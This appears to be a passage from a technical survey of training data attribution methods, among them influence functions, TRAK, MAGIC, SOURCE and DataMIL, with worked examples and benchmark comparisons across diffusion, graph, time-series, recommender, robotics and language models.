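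Sharing the noise accounts for a large part of TID's success. With separate noise, TID scored about the same as DAS, which also uses separate noise. In the main comparison, DAS and D-TRAK did not use shared noise, so TID's lead over these gradient methods comes partly from an easy improvement that they lacked. Liu and colleagues also had to adapt both methods to a kind of diffusion model they were not designed for, and did not include K-FAC Influence in the comparison.

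### When a choice wins without a reason

D-TRAK's function has a real advantage over the loss, even if its advantage over a well-tuned TRAK is smaller than it first appeared. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that D-TRAK's changes were optimised directly for LDS, so it could have won because its designers tried many functions and kept the one that suited that benchmark. But the function also worked on other datasets and in deletion tests, and it beat the loss again in TID, which used a different kind of diffusion model and did not use LDS.

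The derivation of an influence function guarantees that the gradient of the measured quantity is the right one to use only if the model is at a minimum and responds linearly to changes in the data. When neither is true, another gradient can work better, as the "wrong" one did here. The experiment that halved the weights shows that large deletions are not the only source of error.

Without an explanation of why the choice works, though, nobody can tell in advance where it will fail. In the same experiments, replacing the squared output with its largest entry gave an LDS no better than TRAK's with 10 or 100 noise levels. Anyone with a new kind of generator would have to test the choice by retraining, which took 192 training runs for the CIFAR-2 benchmark alone (64 subsets with three models each).

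Shared noise is better evidence for the conjecture than D-TRAK is. It exploits a known feature of diffusion training, takes no extra computation and has a clear explanation, since two gradients are easier to compare when the random noise is the same in both. D-TRAK is specialised mainly in that people tuned it on diffusion models. K-FAC Influence, which uses a general curvature method for neural networks, predicted changes in the loss better than D-TRAK.

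### Graphs

An influence function assumes that deleting one training example leaves the others unchanged. This is false for graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items (nodes), such as scientific papers that cite one another. The network calculates each node's input partly from its neighbours, so deleting a node also changes the inputs of the nodes around it.

Suppose a model averages a node's value with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by a parameter, 2. The query node has a value of 1 and its only neighbour has a value of 4, so the prediction is $2\times2.5=5$. Without the neighbour, it is $2\times1=2$. If the neighbour has no label, it contributes nothing to the training loss, so an ordinary influence function gives it a score of zero. The drop from 5 to 2 comes entirely from the change in the query node's input.

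A labelled node can also act through the training examples around it. If $N(i)$ is the set of labelled nodes whose inputs change when node $i$ disappears, the estimated shift in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\Big[\nabla L(z_i)+\sum_{j\in N(i)}\big(\nabla L(z_j)-\nabla L(z_j')\big)\Big],$$

where $z_j'$ is node $j$ with its new input. The first term is the usual influence function, and the sum replaces each affected example with its changed version. A full estimate must then recalculate the query's own prediction on the altered graph.

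The extra work grows with the number of layers, because each layer passes information one step further. If every node has 10 neighbours and none of them overlap, deleting a node affects 10 others in a one-layer network and 100 in a two-layer network.

The usual tests also need care on graphs, because removing a node changes its neighbours' inputs. If a tester draws a random half of the nodes to compute the LDS, a node with 10 neighbours keeps all of them only about once in a thousand draws, so nearly every remaining example has a new input. The tester could instead delete only the labels and leave the nodes in place, but the test would then measure the effect of not labelling a node rather than the effect of removing it.

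### Time series

A forecasting model usually learns from overlapping windows, each containing a few consecutive readings and the reading that follows. If the model takes 10 readings as input, each reading appears in up to 11 windows, once as the target and 10 times as an input. Deleting one window therefore leaves the reading in up to 10 others.

The overlap can make individual scores misleading even in a very simple model. Suppose the readings are 1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and 1, where the 5 is a sensor error. The model predicts each reading as $\theta$ times the previous one. Fitting $\theta$ by least squares gives the results below.

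| Windows removed | $\theta$ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | |
| The window with 5 as its target | 0.286 | −0.163 |
| The window with 5 as its input | 2.000 | +1.552 |
| Both | 1.000 | +0.552 |

The correct multiplier is 1. Removing either window alone makes the model worse or overshoots, and the two effects sum to 1.389, while the true joint effect is 0.552. An estimator for time series should therefore score a reading, or a block of readings, by removing all the windows that contain it.

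Random subsets of windows hardly test this, because each reading appears in 11 windows and a random half of the windows leaves out all 11 only once in 2,048 draws. A better test would remove whole blocks of time and leave a gap, since joining the two ends would create windows containing sequences that never occurred.

### Recommenders

A recommender system predicts how much each user will like each item. A common method gives every user and item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the product of the two lists. The predictions form a large table of low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few patterns.

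Ordinary representer points don't apply to such a model because they require a linear last layer with a penalty on the squared size of its weights, and the last layer here is a product of two tables. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a version for penalties that favour simple structure in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-Dimensional Models*. One such penalty is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which favours low rank.

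If the trained table is $\hat\Theta=U\Sigma V^\top$, the prediction for user $u$ and item $v$ is a sum over training ratings of the same item:

$$\hat\Theta_{uv}=\sum_{i:\,v_i=v}\alpha_i\,\big(U\Sigma U^\top\big)_{u,u_i},\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{\ell_i'}{n\lambda}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the user and item in training rating $i$, $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of its loss and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The second factor measures how similar the two users are. An equally valid formula uses the same user's ratings of other items, weighted by the similarity between items. Tsai and colleagues suggest averaging the scores when more than one formula is valid.

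The calculation is fast because most ratings have a score of zero. If a user has rated 100 items and 1,000 people have rated the item in question, at most 1,100 ratings have a nonzero score, even if the training set contains millions. Computing the similarity between two users also takes only a few multiplications, one for each pattern in the table.

Like the original representer points, these scores divide up the current prediction and don't estimate the effect of a deletion. Suppose two users each give two items a rating of 2. With half squared error and a penalty of 1 on the singular values, the model predicts 1.5 for every rating. The table shows the scores for the first user's predicted rating of the first item and the effect on it of deleting each rating and refitting the model.

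| Training rating | Representer score | Fall in the prediction after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| User 1, item 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| User 2, item 1 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| User 1, item 2 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| User 2, item 2 | 0 | −0.09 |

The scores add up to 1.5 and rank the ratings correctly. But the sparse formula leaves out the last rating's indirect effect on the prediction, with which it shares no user or item. An example in a boosted ensemble can similarly affect a query without sharing a leaf with it.

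Tsai and colleagues also apply their result to two-tower models, in which one neural network encodes the user and another the item. They treat both networks as fixed and analyse only the final step that combines them, so the scores don't measure influence on the encoders. They note that TracIn applies only to models trained by gradient descent, which may be an inefficient way to train these models.

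Like their method, TracIn's general gradient formula can benefit from a recommender's sparsity if the software takes advantage of it. In a model that stores a separate list of numbers for each user and item, the gradient of a rating's loss is zero except in the lists for that rating's user and item. TracIn therefore needs to compare only ratings that share a user or an item, just as TracIn-WE compares only shared tokens.

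### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Robotics researchers instead keep a general estimator and change the outcome it predicts. In imitation learning, a robot's control program, called its policy, learns to copy recorded demonstrations, but the outcome of interest is how often the robot completes a task. Measuring this success rate requires running the robot many times for each policy, and the rate has no gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

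*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) replaces the success rate with the policy's loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task, which makes it possible to use standard estimators. One is a regression on the results of many training runs, as in datamodels. The other uses metagradients, which come from differentiating through the whole training process.

They checked the substitution on a simulated task in which a robot arm moves an object past a wall. They used the regression method to estimate influence first on the true success rate and then on the loss, and each time trained a policy on the top 10 per cent, by estimated influence, of a mixed set of good and poor demonstrations. Using the loss reduced the final success rate only slightly, and using metagradients reduced it slightly more but took much less time. The policies trained on the selected data succeeded about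 seven times as often as one trained on the whole set. A policy trained only on the target demonstrations almost always failed.

DataMIL also scores sequences of consecutive actions, because the effect of a single action is too small to measure reliably. Grouping actions also reduces the problem of overlapping examples. Across 50 simulated tasks, DataMIL improved performance by 10 per cent over the best earlier methods. Earlier methods mostly choose robot demonstrations that resemble the target in appearance, motion or description, so this result is better evidence that estimating influence helps than that one estimator is better than another.

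*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses influence to decide which demonstrations to record next. A vision–language model proposes tasks that seem relevant, and people record a few demonstrations of each. GUILD then applies MAGIC, an existing metagradient method, to estimate how each demonstration affects the loss on the target task. It averages the scores for each task, people record more demonstrations of the task with the best average, and the process repeats. GUILD has to recalculate the scores each time because a task becomes less useful once the policy has learned it.

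In simulation and on real robots, GUILD used demonstrations more efficiently than unguided collection or collection guided by experienced roboticists. Factored Scaling Curves, an earlier method for guiding collection, trains several policies for each environmental feature it considers, while GUILD needs one training run for each round of scores. DataMIL and GUILD are specialised for robots in the outcome they choose and the way they group data, not in their formulas, so both can adopt a better general estimator without changing the outcome or the grouping.

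## Accurate general estimates from differentiating through training

MAGIC, the metagradient method that GUILD uses for robots, works on any model trained in small, smooth steps, whatever the architecture or type of data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used it to almost perfectly predict the results of retraining an image classifier and two language models. This is the strongest evidence that general estimators can be accurate.

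### How MAGIC works

MAGIC first fixes everything random about training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The same data then always produces the same model, which removes the noise that makes leave-one-out (LOO) scores hard to measure.

Each training example gets a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss throughout training. A weight of 1 is normal and a weight of 0 removes the example. If $f(w)$ is the query's loss after training with weights $w$, the predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is

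$$f(\mathbf 1-\mathbf 1_S)-f(\mathbf 1)\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i,\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=\mathbf 1}.$$

Koh and Liang's formula gives this derivative for a convex model at its minimum. MAGIC differentiates through the training steps, so it doesn't require the model to be convex or to have converged.

Let $s_t$ be the state of training at step $t$, which includes the parameters and anything the optimiser remembers, and let $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$ be the update. MAGIC begins with $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state, and works backwards:

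$$\beta^{(t)}=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1},\qquad \Delta_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1}$$

The first formula computes the credit for the examples used in that step, and the second computes how sensitive the query is to the state before the step. Adding up the credits $\beta^{(t)}$ over all steps gives the exact influence function.

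Suppose a model has one parameter, which is also its prediction. The parameter starts at 0 and is trained on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step uses example A, whose target is 2, and moves the prediction to 1. The second uses example B, whose target is 6, and moves it to 3.5. The outcome to explain is this final prediction. Working backwards from it, we first get B's score, which is $0.5\times(6-1)=2.5$. The second step halves any earlier change in the parameter, and A changed it by 1, so A's score is 0.5. Both scores are correct, since the run ends at 3 without A and at 1 without B, instead of 3.5. TracIn's approach would give A a score of 1, because it ignores what later steps do to earlier changes.

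The backward calculation needs the states in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much memory. Ordinary automatic differentiation stores even more, and would need terabytes for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and repeats parts of the run to recover the others. With 1,024 steps, for instance, one could save every 32nd state, repeat the last 32 steps, work back through them, discard their states and move to the previous 32. This needs memory for about 64 states and one extra pass through training. REPLAY subdivides the segments again, which saves more memory but requires more repetition.

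### SOURCE, an approximate forerunner

Before REPLAY, the largest model to which anyone had applied the exact calculation had about 300,000 parameters, according to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the effect of an example's gradient $g$ over $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ is then proportional to

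$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\,g.$$

Suppose $\eta K$ is 10. If the curvature is 1, SOURCE multiplies $g$ by almost exactly 1, as an influence function does. If the curvature is 0.001, an influence function without damping multiplies $g$ by 1,000, but SOURCE multiplies it by only about 10, because training has not run long enough to move the parameters further. Damping has a similar effect, and the formula suggests a value for it, $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, which people otherwise have to find by trial and error. Later segments multiply the shift by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, which nearly erases it in directions of high curvature and leaves it almost unchanged in directions of low curvature.

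SOURCE estimates curvature with EK-FAC. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. Bae and colleagues tested it on regression, image and text tasks, using models of up to 120 million parameters. With checkpoints from a single run, it had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions on every task. SOURCE also did well when training stopped after three passes through the data, and when a model learned from one dataset and then another. An influence function cannot represent either situation, because it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for all the data.

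### How closely MAGIC matches retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the images removed and 50 test images as queries, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on roughly 270,000 instructions and replies, and used 32 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as queries. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

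MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, which the LDS doesn't measure. The estimates from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, obtained a similar result with their own software. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the LDS over 50 queries.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
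| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

The order follows how much of the training run each method takes into account. TrackStar and EK-FAC use only one checkpoint, and TrackStar also compresses the gradients.

MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent. It extrapolates linearly from the full training set, so it works best for small changes. In the example with A and B, the scores add up to 3, but removing both lowers the model's prediction by 3.5. A score of 0.96 with 1 per cent removed is therefore not comparable with scores from the usual test, which removes half the data.

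Random subsets also rarely contain many related examples. Deleting the highest-scoring data is a harder test in this respect. Quirke and colleagues ran such a test on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on biosecurity texts. They used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Removing the top 10 per cent of tokens and retraining raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent. The test shows that MAGIC finds important tokens, but they tried no other estimator, so it doesn't show whether a faster method would find them equally well.

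Metagradients can also help choose training data. Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly calculated them for Gemma-2B and adjusted how many copies of each example to include. Accuracy on MMLU was 42.5 per cent with data selected this way, 41.8 per cent with data selected by LESS and 41.2 per cent with all the data. On a set of reasoning tasks, accuracy was 36.7 per cent with data selected using metagradients and 35.2 per cent with either alternative.

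### One training run or the average of many

The comparison is somewhat unfair to earlier methods, because most of them were designed to estimate something else. MAGIC predicts how one particular training run would have gone with different data, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested every method on that task. Bae and colleagues derived SOURCE as an average over random orders of the data, and they tested it against outputs averaged over up to 100 retrained models per subset. TRAK also averages over several models. EK-FAC uses only the final parameters, so it doesn't account for when each example appeared during training.

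How much this matters depends on how similar influence is from run to run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) calculated MAGIC scores for small language models trained with different random seeds and found rank correlations of only 0.00 to 0.08 between seeds. Changing the batch size or optimiser gave similar correlations, from −0.01 to 0.09.

If each run's scores are the true average plus unrelated deviations, and scores from two runs have a correlation of $r$, then even a perfect estimate of the average has a correlation of only $\sqrt r$ with one run's scores, which is 0.28 for $r=0.08$. The LDS on small random subsets is roughly the correlation between estimated and true scores, so no estimator of the average could do much better than 0.28 in this setting. Runs on CIFAR-10 may be more alike, but the earlier methods' score of 0.25 could still be close to the best possible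 for an estimate of the average.

Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds would estimate the average, but they do not test this. Averaging could require many runs. By the same reasoning, with $r=0.08$, an average over 10 seeds would have a correlation of 0.68 with the true average, and an average over 100 seeds would have 0.95.

The better target depends on the purpose. Investigating why a particular model gave a harmful answer requires estimates of influence in that model's own training run. A ranking from one run may be almost useless for choosing the next model's data, because that choice depends on effects that will recur.

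### Training must be smooth

MAGIC works only if a small change in the example weights causes a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of these procedures were often infinite or useless. To test a procedure for smoothness, they train once on the original data, once with a small change to the data, and once with twice that change. They then check whether the parameters keep moving in the same direction.

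Widening ResNet-9, moving its normalisation layers before the nonlinear ones and scaling down its final output made training smoother. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the most accurate ones. Adam needs a separate correction because it divides by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which is 500,000 when $v$ is $10^{-12}$. Adding $10^{-6}$ under the square root keeps the derivative below 500.

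MAGIC users may therefore have to change how they train the model. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the analysis begins are enough to make the rest of training smooth, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps. Users also need to be able to repeat the run. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning of models such as Llama, whose developers publish only the final parameters.

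The condition also appears to rule out decision trees, because their splits change abruptly, although none of these papers tests them. Differentiating through boosting would presumably give the same result as LeafInfluence, which misses the effect of any changed split. MAGIC's success is therefore no reason to expect a general gradient method to replace BoostIn or AXIL.

### The price of each query

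MAGIC needs a separate backward calculation for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 query, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But most of their computation can be reused for other queries, so MAGIC would become the slower method somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. A thousand queries would take MAGIC about 250 hours, the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Feldman and Zhang's 4,000 models trained on random subsets can also be reused for any number of queries, so for a thousand queries MAGIC does not need clearly less computation than even retraining.

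*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by sharing backward calculations between queries. Because differentiation is linear, a backward calculation that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients gives the sum of their influence scores. Fifty backward calculations can therefore measure the scores of 50 different mixtures of 500 queries. The method then estimates each query's scores as the closest combination of the mixtures' scores. Finding that combination takes one extra forward calculation per mixture.

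They propose two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to recover the whole table of scores with the smallest total squared error, while SPELL gives every query equal importance. The difference matters because some queries have far larger scores than others. If one query's scores are (100, 0) and another's are (0, 1), measuring only the first captures nearly all of the table's total squared size but gives no information about the second. On CIFAR-10, the sizes of 1,000 queries' scores spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, and a quarter of the queries accounted for 99 per cent of the total squared size.

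Chen and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries, based on 300 models retrained with 1 per cent of the data removed.

| Dataset | Backward calculations | Random mixtures | MAGE | SPELL | MAGIC, with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
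| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| TinyStories | 50 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.995 |
| TinyStories | 100 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

SPELL is clearly the best way to share calculations, but it loses most of MAGIC's accuracy when it uses a tenth as many. Choosing better mixtures would not help much, since even 50 mixtures chosen using the exact scores gave an LDS of only 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on TinyStories. Chen and colleagues did not include TRAK, EK-FAC or SOURCE in their comparison. SPELL's scores with 50 calculations are close to the 0.387 that SOURCE achieved on GPT-2, although the data and training were different. MAGIC's large advantage therefore applies mainly to people with few queries or a lot of computing power.

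### Longer training runs

MAGIC's successes come from fairly short runs. Ilyas and Engstrom trained for 600 steps on CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 256 on TinyStories. There are reasons to expect longer runs to be harder. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related method that follows the training run but approximates its curvature. They removed an example from a single step, repeated the rest of the run and compared the change in loss with the method's estimate. The table shows rank correlations for models trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

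| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

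The estimates improved in every case when the formula used the same optimiser as training, which may partly explain why earlier methods that assume plain gradient descent are weak. But the estimates were still poor at high learning rates, and they got worse as more training steps followed the removal. Each step adds a small error from treating a curved response as a straight line, and later steps can magnify that error.

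Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC itself on longer runs. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic in the training data required multiplying and then adding, while the 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying.

In a full 30,518-step run of the smaller model, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Growth of 0.4 per cent compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, far above the roughly $10^{38}$ that a standard 32-bit number can hold, and 45 per cent of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of this quantity at each step made all the scores finite but not accurate. In two runs, the LDS was 0.22 and 0.17, neither distinguishable from chance with the 12 subsets tested. Strengthening the correction to Adam did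 not solve the problem either, and with a correction of $10^{-4}$ or more, the model no longer learned arithmetic.

MAGIC also worked on short windows of training. The researchers trained the larger model for 100 more steps on new data from each of four checkpoints, and scored only that data. They then removed random 1 per cent subsets and retrained 48 times per window.

| Stage | Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
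|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appears | 0 | 0.99 |
| As it appears | 17 | 0.86 |
| As it develops | 89 | 0.99 |
| Once it is well established | 174 | 0.99 |

A product of gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS of 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows of the larger model where it was tested, so following even 100 steps made a great difference. But with the smaller model, the LDS from following the steps fell to −0.08 in a 400-step window and to 0.08 when each step used 64 blocks of text instead of 512. The number of steps and the batch size changed together in these experiments, so it is unclear which mattered more.

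### From single examples to whole kinds of data

Patterns across kinds of data carried over between runs, although the rankings of individual blocks did not. Lee and colleagues had written the arithmetic in four formats. They divided each format's share of the most helpful and most harmful 5 per cent of blocks by its share of the data, so chance would give a ratio of 1. They also removed each format in turn, trained for eight passes through the remaining data and counted the problems solved, averaged over three seeds. The ratios in the table are from the window in which the skill was appearing.

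| Format | Ratio, most helpful | Ratio, most harmful | Problems solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Separate facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Computer code | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Instructions in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 |

Worked examples were essential, yet they were nearly as common among the most harmful blocks as among the most helpful, and their average score was close to zero. Adding up the scores would therefore have greatly underestimated what the model lost without them. Worked examples mattered partly because the test used the same format. Still, the result shows that an accurate score for one block in a short window may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole kind of data over a longer period.

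*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) argues that any method that adds up separate scores has this weakness, and that more computation cannot remove it. Gunn's alternative includes the interactions. In the example with A and B, the prediction is $w_A+3w_B-\tfrac12w_Aw_B$, and the last term accounts for the 0.5 that the separate scores miss. Storing every interaction is impractical, since 50,000 examples form 1.25 billion pairs. Gunn's method instead changes all the weights together in random directions, calculates higher derivatives along each direction and uses them to estimate the interactions in any set of examples that someone later wants to remove. The preparation does not depend on the query, so the method would also avoid the computation that MAGIC needs for each query.

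Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough. But the computation and storage grow with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 would take about 10,000 times as much computation as training, and as much storage as 10,000 models. The evidence that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough in real training comes from a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

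## Benchmarks that run the same estimators on several models

Researchers who propose an estimator usually choose the models, rival methods and metric for its first test. *TRAK*, for example, reports that its method balances accuracy and speed better than every rival on every model tested. But Park and colleagues chose those models and rivals, and tuned part of their method to the linear datamodeling score (LDS) that they used to judge it. In *quanda*, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) warn that results from separate studies are often not directly comparable, because independently developed tests differ in their assumptions and details. A benchmark keeps these choices the same for every method, so it can show whether an estimator keeps its rank when the model or the data change.

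Estimators' ranks can be more stable than their scores. Two groups have tested the same four estimators on GPT-2 with Wikipedia text, both using Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues that contains the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. Quirke and colleagues measured the LDS. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead removed one passage at a time, repeated the same training run and calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the actual changes in loss.

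| Method | LDS | Correlation with removing one passage |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.833 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.773 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.681 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.523 |

SOURCE's score doubled and TrackStar's nearly tripled, but the order stayed the same.

### Small models with noisy data

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods on six tabular datasets, two text datasets and one image dataset, using 1,000 training examples from each. It mainly tested logistic regression, fitted to features from pretrained networks for the text and image datasets. Each method scored the training examples by their effect on the whole model, not on a single query.

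| Task | Best methods | Weak methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels | Data-OOB | Leave-one-out (LOO), AME, LAVA |
| Finding inputs with added noise | LAVA | LOO, AME |
| Removing the most valuable examples first | AME and the Shapley methods | Data-OOB |
| Adding the least valuable examples first | Data-OOB | LOO, LAVA |

No method led on every task. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset with 20 per cent of its labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65 for finding the flipped labels, compared with 0.53 for nearest-neighbour Shapley values and 0.29 for random scores. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags. Flagging half the data at random would give 0.29.

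Data-OOB trains many models on random samples drawn with replacement and scores each example by how often the models trained without it predict its label correctly. Each example is missing from about 37 per cent of the samples, so with 1,000 models its score is based on roughly 370 predictions. Mislabelled examples score low, while typical ones score high because models can learn to predict their labels from the rest of the data. Removing a typical example therefore changes little, which probably explains why Data-OOB often did worse than random choice at finding the most helpful examples.

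LAVA measures how far the training data as a whole is from the validation data, and how that distance changes when one example gets more weight. It doesn't train a model. AME fits a regression to the results of models trained on random subsets, and the regression's penalty sets many scores to zero. Jiang and colleagues think these zeros are why AME found so few wrong labels, since their test splits the scores into a high and a low group.

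Two details limit what the benchmark shows about influence estimators. Its "influence function" is Feldman and Zhang's comparison of models trained with and without an example, so that method's weak results are not evidence against Koh and Liang's formula. Jiang and colleagues also measured accuracy on only 100 validation examples, so every LOO score is a multiple of 0.01. Most are probably zero, because removing one of the 1,000 training examples rarely changes any of the 100 predictions.

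Jiang and colleagues repeated the two detection tasks with a decision tree and a support vector machine on four datasets to see whether the results depended on the model. Data-OOB was still best at detecting wrong labels, and LAVA was still best at detecting noisy inputs. The scores of LAVA and nearest-neighbour Shapley did not change, because neither method uses the model being tested.

Nearest-neighbour Shapley was the only method in the benchmark restricted to one kind of model. It did about as well as the two general Shapley methods and was among the fastest, while those two were the slowest. This supports the part of the conjecture about speed, but supports the part about accuracy less well. In the removal and addition tests, Jiang and colleagues refitted a logistic regression, so the nearest-neighbour classifier was only a stand-in for that model. None of the four tasks tested an example's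 influence on a particular prediction.

### From linear models to image and music networks

The dattri library, released in 2024, benchmarks estimators in six settings, including image classification, text generation and music generation. It scores them on how well they find wrong labels, how closely they correlate with LOO, and their LDS. Influence functions did well on linear models, but TRAK beat the other methods in most settings. This fits the theory behind influence functions, which assumes a convex loss. Logistic regression meets that assumption and deep networks do not, so influence functions can fall behind other methods when only the model changes. The benchmark leaves out Shapley values and other methods that need extensive retraining.

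Raw scores are harder to compare across models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRAK's LDS was about twice as high on a small image network as on a fine-tuned GPT-2. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that TRAK worked less well on text, since random variation between retrained models also limits the score. Zhang and colleagues add that the LDS can't measure how well an estimator explains a specific trained model.

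Bareeva and colleagues designed quanda mainly for image classifiers. It offers three kinds of test: comparison with retraining, usefulness in a practical task, and checks that scores have expected properties, such as depending on the model's parameters. Their example compares representer points, a fast influence function, TracIn and TRAK on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. Averaging over several trained models is an important part of TRAK's design, but quanda explains a single model, so it tests a weaker version of TRAK than the one in the original paper. The restriction makes sense for someone who has only one model.

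quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* now also covers the LDS, the library's most expensive benchmark. Users can save the outputs of the retrained models and reuse them for every estimator, so a new method needs no new retraining.

### Language models from 1 to 8 billion parameters

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe training examples and tracing facts. It compared them with simple baselines, such as BM25 and similarity between internal representations, and with classifiers built to detect unsafe text.

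For the safety task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples were hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. The first number in each cell is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random ranking gives under 0.01. The second is from a harder version in which the harmless data included safe replies to unsafe requests.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
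| Similar representations | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.70, 0.52 | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.63, 0.37 |
| Gradients at unit length | 0.58, 0.47 | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Plain gradient products | 0.52, 0.33 | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.23 |
| EK-FAC | 0.57, 0.31 | 0.61, 0.33 | too large |

LESS was the best of these methods on Pythia but did much worse than similar representations on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The safe replies hardly affected WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, which scored 0.83 in the first version and 0.82 in the second. These replies misled the other methods because they resemble unsafe examples in style and subject.

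To test fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training text with false ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that word overlap would no longer identify the right passages. The first number below is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), and the second is recall among the top 50 passages.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.77, 0.31 | 0.68, 0.24 | 0.83, 0.31 |
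| Similar representations | 0.79, 0.38 | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.97, 0.63 |
| Gradients at unit length | 0.84, 0.49 | 0.84, 0.58 | 0.97, 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.77, 0.50 | 0.81, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.49 |
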